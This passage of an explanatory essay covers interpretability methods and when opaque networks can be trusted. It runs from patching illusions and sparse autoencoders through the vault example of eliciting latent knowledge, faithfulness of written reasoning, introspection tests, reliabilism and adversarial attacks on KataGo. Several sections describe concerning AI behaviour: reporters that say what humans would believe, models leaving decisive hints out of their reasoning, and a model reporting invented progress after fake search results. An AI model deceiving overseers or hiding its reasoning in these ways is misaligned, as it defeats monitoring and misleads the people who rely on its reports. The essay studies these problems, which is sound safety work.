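Patching a whole component is rather crude, so researchers often patch only a particular mixture of units, and search for the mixture that changes the output as they predicted. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that such a search can succeed by waking up a part of the network that is normally dormant. A network with three units is enough to show how. It receives a number and should output the same number. Its first unit copies the number, but nothing reads that unit. Its second unit is always 0. Its third unit copies the number and does the real work. The output is

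2 × second unit + third unit

For an input of 3, the units are 3, 0 and 3, and the output is 3. For an input of 7, they are 7, 0 and 7, and the output is 7. Suppose someone patches the average of the first two units from the second run into the first run. That average is 1.5 in the first run and 3.5 in the second, so the patch raises both units by 2. The units become 5, 2 and 3, and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

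The output has changed exactly as it would if the mixture carried the number, but one unit in the mixture affects nothing and the other normally never changes. Researchers can catch the mistake by patching each unit separately, which has no effect, or by checking real inputs, none of which ever gives the second unit a value of 2.

Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that, by the definition Makelov and colleagues used, some good explanations would also count as illusions. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) The reply is a reason not to reject every explanation that meets the definition, but researchers still need to check whether a patch has put the network into a state that it would never reach by itself.

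*Position* (2026), a paper about unstated assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, lists this among the things researchers take for granted when they patch. They also assume that they have found all the causal routes to the behaviour and that their measure of the behaviour reflects what they care about. The paper's example is a well-known study of sentences like the one about John and Mary, in which researchers patched ten components of GPT-2 without stating the assumption that these were the only routes.

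### Rebuilding the behaviour

Researchers should be able to replace a network with a complete account of it and get the same outputs. They have done this for some small networks that add. But different steps can produce the same outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, in which an explanation gives the same answers as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, in which its intermediate steps also match the network's. For example, a program that looks up sums in a table and one that adds column by column can give the same answers for all numbers up to 99. They are behaviourally faithful to each other but not explanatorily faithful, because their intermediate steps differ.

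Researchers often try to rebuild the activations of a language model's layer using sparse autoencoders, like those that picked out features in the vision models. An autoencoder's first half gives each feature a strength, which is usually zero. Its second half multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, which is a fixed pattern of activations, and adds up the results. Researchers train the autoencoder to match the original activations closely while using few features. People or software then label each feature based on what makes it active, with labels such as "legal documents".

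Requiring an autoencoder to use few features at a time assumes that the network does the same. Take a layer with two units and an autoencoder with three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). Activations of (2.1, 2.1) could consist of 2.1 of the first feature plus 2.1 of the second, or just 3 of the third. The autoencoder would use the third feature alone because one feature is fewer than two. If the network had detected two separate things that often occur together, such as white gills and long grass, the autoencoder would have merged them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use sparse autoencoders to show that even a method without human labels depends on human theory, since anyone who uses one assumes that features are rarely active and combine by addition.

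One way to test whether the features belong to the network is to train two autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random numbers they start from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with a layer of Llama 3 8B. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30% of the features were shared. The rule for a match is less strict than it may sound. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows their method, requires a similarity above 0.7, so two directions can be about 45 degrees apart and still match. (In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.)

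The share of stable features depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), after training on a billion pieces of text, about 64% of features were stable at a sparsity setting of 64, about 56% at 128 and almost none at 256. Statistics from a single autoencoder could also predict which features would be stable. Given one stable and one unstable feature, they ranked the two correctly about 87% of the time, so a researcher could get some idea of which features to distrust without training several autoencoders.

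Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that an autoencoder's stable features contribute most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial details of the text, but as a group they also capture structure that recurs from one autoencoder to the next. Autoencoders can therefore describe a layer well as a whole even when their individual features differ. The finding gives less support to the claim that a particular feature is the network's concept of honesty.

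Results from artificial data are more worrying, because researchers know the true features of that data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) report that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well using the wrong features.

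They also made autoencoders for real language models, but forced either the features' directions or their patterns of activity to stay random. Nobody would expect random features to match the network's own, so these autoencoders should have scored much worse than ordinary ones. The table gives the scores.

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.87 | 0.90 |
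| Reading out a property from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's behaviour by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last two rows bear on whether autoencoders are useful in practice. The scores aren't bad, but learning the features contributed very little to them, and Korznikov and colleagues say that negative results on practical tasks are accumulating. They conclude that the usual tests can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, which leaves open the possibility that some have. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as one practical way to divide up the activations rather than as a list of what the model uses. That seems about right, and it means that a feature's label is a hypothesis that needs an intervention to support it.

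### When several accounts pass

Strong evidence can fit two rival explanations, as it did for the networks that combine shuffles of cards. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched very small networks for every explanation that meets the field's standards, to see how often this happens. They found that explanations were not unique in any of the ways they examined.

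For example, suppose a lamp with two switches is on when exactly one switch is up. A network could calculate whether the lamp is on as "at least one is up, but not both", or as "only the first is up, or only the second is". Both methods give the right answer for all four switch positions. If the network contains two copies of either method, each copy is a separate circuit that reproduces the behaviour, and a researcher who found one might never look for the other.

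A single circuit can have more than one interpretation. For example, a unit might be very active only when two switches are both up. It represents "both are up" if high activity stands for "true", but "at least one is down" if low activity stands for "true". Méloux and colleagues also found that several algorithms could pass a causal test on the same network, and that one algorithm could match several places in it.

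This causal test is part of a framework called causal abstraction, which matches each variable in a proposed algorithm with part of a network's activity. Suppose a network is given two pairs of colours and must output yes if the colours match within both pairs or within neither, and no otherwise. For red, red, blue, green, the correct output is no, because only the first pair matches. A researcher proposes that one part of the activity represents whether the first pair matches. To test this, she replaces that part with the corresponding activity from a run in which the first pair was green and red. If she is right, the network should now output yes, as if neither pair matched. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that prove correct.

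To decide which part of the activity to copy, researchers train an alignment map, which translates activity into the algorithm's variables and back. They usually allow only linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that a map of unlimited complexity can match any algorithm for a task to any network that does the task. The proof mainly assumes that every layer retains enough information to identify the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some state that produces it.

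A complicated enough map can work out the input from the network's activity, run the algorithm itself, and then write in whatever activity makes the network give the required answer. An overly powerful probe similarly computes the answer itself instead of reading it from the network.

Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. Using the Pythia language models, they tested a simple algorithm for completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. With a flexible map, the algorithm reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which could not complete any sentence sensibly. In a separate test, the model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training.

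Linear maps were a better guide, since their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this into a principled reason to trust linear maps. These maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned some of the task too. Allowing only linear maps would also exclude some good explanations, such as labelling each number by its exponent, which made sense of networks that multiply. Though nonlinear, that labelling is one short rule that covers every number, whereas a map with eight layers may be as hard to understand as the network.

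Some rival interpretations are the same interpretation in different words. Sun and Toneva treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. "Exactly one switch is up" and "the switches are in different positions" are equivalent in this sense. The two methods for the lamp are not, because a network could calculate whether at least one switch is up without calculating whether only the first is up.

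This reduces the number of real rivals, but the result depends on the level of detail. If only the lamp matters, every correct method is equivalent. Sun and Toneva say that their definition fails unless someone fixes a level first. Their guarantees also rely on a linear measure of how similar two networks' activity is, so the problem that Sutter and colleagues raise still applies.

When rival interpretations differ, researchers have to find an experiment for which those interpretations predict different results. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice, whose brains are active on both sides while they prepare a movement. Each side might sustain its own activity, or the two might hold it redundantly or depend on each other. When neuroscientists briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement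 was due. Together, these results suggest that either side can sustain the activity and help restore the other, though neither result would have settled much alone.

### A preference for human concepts

Researchers look for concepts they know, partly because they have to start somewhere. The researcher studying the mushroom network would probably try gill colour early, because guidebooks mention it. If she could read gill colour with a probe, and intervening on it had some effect, she might well stop there. She would be less likely to test a faint, unnamed pattern on the cap, even if it explained more of the network's answers.

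The labels on features can also mislead. The features of partly random autoencoders were almost as interpretable as those of trained ones, so a convincing label is weak evidence that the network uses the feature. People are good at seeing what a handful of examples have in common, even when that isn't why the examples were grouped together.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the field depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, which they call explanatory optimism. They think the project would be intractable without it. A researcher who accepts this conjecture can treat every failure to explain a network as a sign that she hasn't found the explanation yet. That attitude may help keep a research programme going, but it makes the conjecture very hard to test.

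Researchers should still prefer explanations that people can follow, because the forager can't use any other kind. The bias comes from preferring familiar explanations to unfamiliar ones that people could also learn. One remedy is to test both kinds in the same way. If an unnamed pattern on the cap predicts the network's answers better than gill colour does, the researcher should report that, even if she can't yet describe the pattern well.

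### Predictions that could fail

An interpretation that predicts results is easier to trust than one that is made to fit them afterwards. Sun and Toneva's study has a small example of each. They expected GPT-2 to use something like its method for identifying parts of speech when it predicted full stops and closing brackets, which depend mostly on grammar, but no more than usual when it predicted articles and prepositions. This is roughly what they found. Opening brackets and punctuation in general showed only a small effect, and they suggest that this is because placing them depends more on meaning. That explanation is plausible, but they could have offered a different one if the effect had been large.

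New inputs are a good test of an interpretation because the researcher hasn't fitted it to them. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, its accuracy was low. The map had learned how to get the right results for particular names, not how the model handles names in general. Testing it on the training names would not have revealed this.

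It also helps to predict what should not change. Tsiokos set the criteria for each experiment before running it. One experiment swapped the activity for a single total between two boards. If the alignment had correctly identified that total, the other four should have stayed the same. In 188 to 436 of 1,024 swaps, depending on the network, another total changed too. Tsiokos concludes only that this test can't show that the network uses the totals, since a different alignment might have worked. That conclusion is fair, but it would be wrong to keep trying alignments until one passed and report only that one.

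The researcher who thinks that the mushroom network relies on gill colour could write down the following before she tests it:

- If she edits photographs of field mushrooms to give them white gills, the network will call at least 90% of them death caps.
- If she replaces the grass in the background with fallen leaves, fewer than 5% of its answers will change.
- If she patches the activity for gill colour from one photograph into another, a probe for the shape of the cap will give the same reading as before.
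- If she shows it parasol mushrooms, which are edible but have white gills, and none were in its training data, it will usually call them death caps.

She can choose the percentages, but she has to do so in advance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose, so a forager deciding what to eat should ask for more precision than a researcher who is just curious.

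The prediction about parasols is probably the most informative of the four. A network that had learned to tell mushroom species apart would identify parasols correctly, whereas one that relies on gill colour should make a particular mistake. If the network identifies them correctly, it is better than the researcher described, and the researcher has to look for another explanation.

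## Can a network report what it represents in terms people understand?

The forager could skip much of this testing if her mushroom network could reliably report which features it had used. But an answer such as "white gills" would be another output shaped by training. If people rewarded explanations that sounded like a guidebook, the network could learn to mention white gills regardless of which features it had used.

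### The vault and the camera

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu turned this worry into a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. An AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating doors, traps and other controls that are too complicated for people to run. One part of it, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and pick actions that seem to keep the diamond safe.

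Suppose a thief is going to prop a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one. The predicted video will show a diamond on its stand, but to predict it this well, the predictor may have to represent the thief and the photograph. Latent knowledge is information like this, which a model learns during training because it lowers the loss, but which doesn't appear in the output. In a talk also titled *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano gives the simpler example of a video model that infers the positions and speeds of objects in order to predict the next frame.

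To extract this knowledge, people could train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases where they were sure of the answer. This training could produce two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* would find what the predictor represents about the diamond and put it into human terms. A *human simulator* would work out what the camera will show, then give the answer a person watching the video would give.

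| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | A diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty stand | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| A thief puts a photograph in front of the camera, then takes the diamond | A diamond | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

The human simulator and the direct translator agree whenever the camera gives a true picture, which is also when people can label the cases correctly. If the training data includes a few thefts hidden from the camera by a photograph, those cases favor the human simulator, because people will label them "safe". With three such cases among 1,000, the human simulator would match all 1,000 labels and the direct translator would match only 997.

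Clever Hans was a human simulator of a sort. His taps followed what the questioner believed, so they were right whenever the questioner was.

### Translating between two models of the world

ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. *Prizes for ELK proposals* represents both models as Bayes nets, diagrams of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. If each diagram has a variable for where the diamond is, the direct translator only has to copy its value from the AI's diagram to the human's. Simulating a person is more work, so training that favors simple solutions might produce the direct translator.

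The predictor might have no such variable. It might instead track thousands of quantities describing how light and weight are distributed around the vault, none of which stands for a diamond. The translator would then need a long set of rules to decide which combinations of these quantities amount to a diamond on its stand. The human simulator would need nothing extra, because the predictor produces the video anyway and the person watching it is no more complicated than before. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the wrong reporter more strongly as the predictor's concepts get stranger. If Yudkowsky is right that an AI's concepts are utterly alien, this would be the normal situation.

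Some questions may not have a correct translation. If a thief replaced the diamond one atom at a time with identical atoms, people would disagree about whether the original was still there. Christiano sets such cases aside and argues that eliciting knowledge only where there is little doubt about what the network knows, or how to describe it, would achieve much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely.

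### Proposed ways out

ARC wants a training method that works in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal if anyone can describe a plausible way for it to fail, even an unlikely one.

The most practical proposal is to install more cameras and sensors that monitor one another. ARC thinks this is sensible but not enough, because a sufficiently sophisticated system might find a plan that fools them all. ARC also dislikes making people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

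People could instead study the vault scientifically before labeling each case, so that they judge it better. But the reporter could then learn to simulate these better-informed judges. *Prizes for ELK proposals* supposes that training can produce kinds of understanding that scientific inquiry, in steps people can follow, could not reach with similar computing power. If so, some thefts will fool the judges but not the predictor.

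ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of imagined worlds. The diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, but the camera shows the same thing in both. A human simulator, which reports what a person would believe from the camera footage, has to give the same answer in both worlds, so we could reward reporters whose answers differ. But this rewards any difference that depends on the hidden facts, even a change of wording. A reporter could say "the diamond is safe" in one world and "yes, it is safe" in the other.

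One reader of *Prizes for ELK proposals* suggested forcing the AI to use concepts compatible with human ones, but says ARC thought its existing counterexamples covered the idea. Even then, the reporter might build a small separate model of what people would say, which might not be very hard.

These counterexamples show that nobody has a guarantee, but not that ordinary training usually produces a human simulator. Experiments can give some idea of whether it does. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* studied language models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, could usually still read the right answer from the activations. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the performance gap between the models' answers with "Bob" in the prompt and their answers without it, and 75% on questions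 harder than those used to train the probe.

The second figure is more relevant to the vault, where people want answers to questions they can't check. It is encouraging, but the experiment is close to the easy case Christiano describes. The researchers knew the right answers, the answers used ordinary concepts, and the models had learned to give wrong answers only when they saw a particular name.

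### Does written reasoning describe how a model got its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People naturally read it as a report of how the model reached its conclusion. A chain of thought is *faithful* if the written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint, including a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer and an answer embedded in the question's metadata. If adding the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, the model had evidently used the hint, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint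 in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

The method shows that a hint mattered without anyone interpreting activations. But planted hints are artificial, and a model might leave one out while accurately describing everything else it did. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard tests without hints. One sign is giving the same answer to opposite questions. For example, a model might say yes both when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Loire and when asked whether the Loire is longer than the Rhine, with a different argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the model may have written both to support a "yes" it reached some other way. Models trained to reason at length did better, but were still not entirely faithful.

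Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself, and *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut it short, added mistakes or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after someone changes a 7 to a 9 in the middle of its working, it probably wasn't relying on that line. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports the objection that all such tests measure whether outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. That seems right. Even if a model consistently said it used the column method for every sum, the explanation could be false, as it was when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59.

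Someone watching a model for signs of trouble may only need the text to reveal the important factors. *Lie to Me* calls this monitorability, and notes that a model can seem faithful but be hard to monitor because it leaves out something crucial. In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability in the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model.

### Asking a model about its own states

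A model's remarks about itself could also come from human writing, since language models are trained on many descriptions of people thinking and can produce similar descriptions of themselves. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that one model's description of the process behind its "creative" writing was not introspection.

They do accept a humbler example, in which a model correctly inferred its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. A model can do this by noticing that the text it has just written is unusually wild or dull. By a stricter standard that wouldn't count. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires four things of an introspective report:

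- It describes the internal state correctly.
- It depends on that state, so that changing the state would change the report.
- The influence stays inside the model and doesn't pass through text it has already written.
- The report comes from a representation of the state itself, and isn't just the state spilling out as words.

A reader could estimate a model's temperature from the same text. The stricter standard fits this question better because people want to learn something from a self-report that they couldn't have worked out by watching the model.

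*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used a method called concept injection to test whether models can report what they represent. Researchers find the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, add it to a model's activations while the model is doing something else, and ask whether it notices anything unusual. Because they put the pattern there, they know the right answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that when the concept was text in capital letters, a model described something overly intense and high in volume. Models noticed the injected concept only some of the time, and the paper that introduced the method warns that nothing like the test happens in ordinary use.

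A model's answer also depends heavily on how the question is asked. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept while a model read some text, removed the injection, and then asked whether there had been one. The probability of a "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so a denial was almost no evidence that nothing had been injected. When the prompt also explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection and only to about 0.8% without one. The model therefore had information about the injection that it rarely reported when asked the plain question.

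Even with the better version, the reliability of a "yes" depends on how common injections are. A "yes" would be right about 98% of the time if half of all runs contained an injection, but only about 5% of the time if one run in 1,000 did, because false alarms, though rare, would then far outnumber the real cases.

Results outside the injection experiments are also mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a comparison of models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities, so on grammar, at least, asking the model about itself gave no privileged information.

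### States that a model is ready to put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for internal states that a model could put into words, whether or not it did.

They began by calculating how a tiny change to the activations in one layer would affect the network's final layer, at the same place in the text and at every later place. They averaged these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts. For a layer *l*, this gives a grid of numbers

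*J*ₗ = average of (change in final activations / change in layer *l*'s activations)

To score every word in the vocabulary, the method multiplies a layer's activations by this grid, rescales the result and applies the network's usual conversion from activations to words. The grid is averaged over texts because a change might make a model more likely to write "spider" in one odd text for reasons unrelated to spiders. Suppose that nudging a unit raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 in one text, lowers it by 0.3 in another and does nothing in a third. The average is zero, so the method ignores that unit when scoring "spider".

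The Jacobian lens is a method that gives each word its own direction in the activations. The J-space consists of the patterns that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can make.

Words can be active in the J-space without appearing in the text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" was active in its middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and changed nothing else, and the model's answer went from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

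In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the activity for each concept into the part inside the J-space, which held only about 6–7% of the variance (a measure of how much activity varies), and the rest. When they swapped the J-space part for that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

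The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in any layer's activations, but the swaps show that a small share of the variance can have most of the effect on what the model reports. The share of variance therefore doesn't measure how much of the model's processing people would miss by reading only the J-space.

### When the report and the behaviour come apart

Some of the model's abilities hardly depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model said French when asked for the language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

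The report of "French" was based on an internal state, and a check of the J-space alone would have shown that the two agreed. But the report predicted poorly what the model would write next. The report and the continuation used different representations of the passage's language.

The model also tracks the length of a line of text so that it can break the line in the right place. No numbers appeared in the J-space while the model was continuing a text, but they did appear when someone asked for the line's length. A swap that replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke its lines. The model can therefore make a quantity available for a report on request while using it elsewhere in a form that the swap doesn't affect.

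People have a somewhat similar limit on what they can report about their own thinking. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that human introspection is largely restricted to slow, step-by-step thinking, and that people often invent explanations for the rest.

This distinction may explain why written reasoning is informative for some tasks and not for others. When the researchers suppressed the most active words in the J-space across many layers, the model could still classify the mood of a text, but its accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell almost to zero. Its accuracy on maths problems fell much less if it wrote out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were now in the text. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides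 of language models, similarly argues in his part of the commentary that the hardest tasks need more steps than a model can do in one pass through its layers, so it has to write some of them down. A model can use a hint that gives away the answer without such working, which may be why models so often left the hint out of their written reasoning. Nanda expects larger models to do more in a single pass, and doubts that monitoring written reasoning will work forever.

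The J-space sometimes contains things that a model could have said but didn't. In a test, Claude Opus 4.5 received made-up search results about Anthropic closing its interpretability team. It ignored them in its reply and reported invented progress in the field. While it read the results, "fake", "fraud" and "injection" were prominent in the J-space, which suggests that the model had recognised a trick without mentioning it.

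These readings can mislead. The lens identifies concepts by single words or parts of words, so it shows "prompt injection" as two items, and it can't show how concepts relate. People can't make sense of some readings. Nanda repeated the core experiments on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and found the main claims convincing, but he expects many false positives. He thinks the lens is better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

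A bigger limitation for the vault is that the method starts from a vocabulary people made. If the predictor relied on a concept that has no word, the lens might miss it or show several loosely related words. The method shows that language models have many states that translate easily into human terms, but it can't show how much of the rest would translate if someone had the right words.

### Checking a report

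A network's report is evidence about an internal state if a different state would have led to a different report. People also want to know whether that state affected the behaviour they care about. A researcher could test both at once. Suppose a network identifies a mushroom in a photograph as a death cap, and its explanation cites the white gills. The researcher could change the network's internal activity for gill colour, leave the photograph alone, and ask for the identification and explanation again to see whether either changes.

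| | The explanation changes | The explanation stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The identification changes** | Both depend on this activity | The network used gill colour, but its explanation came from somewhere else |
| **The identification stays the same** | The explanation reflects a state that the identification didn't need | Neither depends on it, or she changed the wrong activity |

The swap from Spanish to French belongs in the bottom left, because the model named a different language but kept writing in the old one. If her result falls in the top left, she should still repeat the test with other photographs and other kinds of mushroom, because a network may use gill colour only some of the time.

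This test requires a researcher to already have a good idea of where the network represents gill colour, and she can't get that from the explanation she is testing. It also doesn't rule out a human simulator, because a simulator's answers also depend on internal activity, specifically the activity that determines what the camera will show. Detecting a simulator requires cases where people know the truth but an ordinary observer would be fooled. The vault's owners could stage thefts with photographs, keep these cases out of the training data, and check whether the reporter outputs "stolen". But they can only stage tricks they have thought of, and a reporter that simulated a well-informed person might answer correctly in all of those cases.

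## When is it reasonable to rely on a network that nobody understands?

People often have to decide whether to use a network's answers without a well-tested interpretation of the network or a self-report from it that they can trust. They face similar decisions about medicines and about experts whose reasoning they can't follow, and they usually go by past results. Philosophers disagree about how far a good record can replace understanding.

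### Opacity and reliability

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person if she doesn't know everything about its steps that is relevant to whether the result is right. The process is *essentially* opaque if a being like her could never know all of this. He was writing about computer simulations, but large networks are an even clearer case. A language model with a billion weights does roughly a billion multiplications for each word it produces. At one multiplication per second, a person would need about 32 years to work through the calculation for a single word.

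In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner distinguish two sources of opacity. Training produces a network without an explanation of how it works, so someone has to work one out afterwards. That explanation may also be too complicated for people to understand. Researchers overcame both obstacles for small networks that add numbers around a circle, as on a clock, because the explanation needed only a little trigonometry. For a large language model, they might find an explanation and still be unable to understand it.

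*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that people can reasonably trust the results of an opaque simulation if the process that produces them is reliable, which roughly means that it usually gives correct results. Durán and Formanek call this view computational reliabilism. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) presents it as an externalist theory, which means that a belief can be justified by facts about its source that the believer can't inspect. For example, a woman with good eyesight can know there is a cup on the table without knowing how her retina works.

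She does need some reason to think her eyesight is good, and Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such reasons. For a network that identifies mushrooms, they might look like this:

- **Verification and validation:** programmers check that the software does what they intended, and compare its answers with laboratory identifications.
- **Robustness analysis:** testers change the lighting or the camera and see whether the answers stay the same.
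- **A history of successes and failures:** people look at how this network and others like it have done in use.
- **Expert knowledge:** mycologists help to design the tests and judge whether the results make sense.

None of this requires anyone to know whether the network uses gill colour.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

Alex London, who works on the ethics of medicine, argued in 2019 that if an opaque network diagnoses patients more accurately than a tool doctors can explain, insisting on an explanation could harm patients. Doctors have long relied on trials and experience to prescribe drugs they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods.

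He adds that medical explanations have often been wrong. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning of sudden death, so doctors had a convincing reason to prescribe drugs that suppress them. When researchers finally compared some of these drugs with a placebo in the late 1980s, patients on the drugs were more than twice as likely to die.

This is a strong argument against trusting an explanation that nobody has tested. It supports trusting a network only if its tests are as good as drug trials, and often they are not. A good drug trial measures whether patients get better, but many tests of diagnostic networks measure only whether the network's output matches the labels doctors gave to old scans, sometimes from the same hospitals that supplied the training data. The pneumonia network that recognised hospitals by their metal tokens would have passed such a test.

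Medicines can also fail under conditions they weren't tested in. Many adults took thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s with apparently good results. Those results didn't show whether it was safe during pregnancy, and it caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it.

### What 3,000 successes support

The strength of a record can be calculated, at least in the simplest case. Suppose a network has an unknown failure rate *p*, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is

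(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A higher failure rate would make such a record even less likely. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials. (The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound. It isn't the probability that this particular network is safe, which also depends on what people knew about it beforehand.)

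The bound is useful but weaker than it sounds. A network that fails once in 1,000 uses makes about 1,000 mistakes in a million. Showing by trials alone that a network fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 photographs show only 30 mushrooms, with 100 pictures of each, a network that recognises one picture of a mushroom will probably recognise the other 99. The test is then closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and 30 successes show only that the failure rate is probably below about 10%.

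Most importantly, the bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose the network never fails on ordinary mushrooms but misidentifies half of those covered in frost. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a frosty mushroom, a random test of 3,000 photographs has a 74% chance of including none. The network's overall failure rate is only 0.005%, but a forager who goes out on a freezing morning may photograph only frosty mushrooms, and for her the rate is 50%. Similarly, the network that planned taxi routes in Manhattan was almost perfect until an unexpected turn took the taxi off its route.

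### How superhuman Go programs lost

A network can fail more often when an opponent deliberately chooses inputs to make it fail. In the board game Go, players place stones to surround territory and can capture a group of stones by surrounding it completely. By 2023, Go programs had been stronger than the best human players for years. That year, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published a study of KataGo, one of the strongest programs. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against a version playing at a superhuman level.

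The adversary was bad at Go, and human amateurs could beat it easily. It beat KataGo mostly by getting the program to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo played as though the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the technique and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without help from a computer during play.

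The same group later tested three defences. They looked at a version of KataGo that had trained on positions showing the attack, trained another through repeated rounds against new adversaries, and built a program with a different kind of network. Some of these programs could resist known attacks, but none withstood an adversary newly trained against it. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. Researchers had apparently taught the programs to recognise particular versions of the trick without fixing the weakness behind it.

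This is a hard case for reliabilism because KataGo's record was superb. A defender can fairly reply that robustness analysis is one of Durán and Formanek's four sources, and KataGo turned out not to be robust. But this reply helps only after someone has found the attack. Before then, the record, the experts and the ordinary tests all gave people reason to trust it.

The case also illustrates the generality problem, an old difficulty for reliabilism. A process is reliable only relative to some range of cases, and any single case belongs to many ranges. A game between KataGo and Pelrine is a game of Go, a game against an amateur, and a game against someone exploiting a known weakness. KataGo is extremely reliable in the first two ranges and very unreliable in the third. Someone has to decide which range matters, and knowing what the program is doing makes it easier to decide well.

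### Proteins with altered pockets

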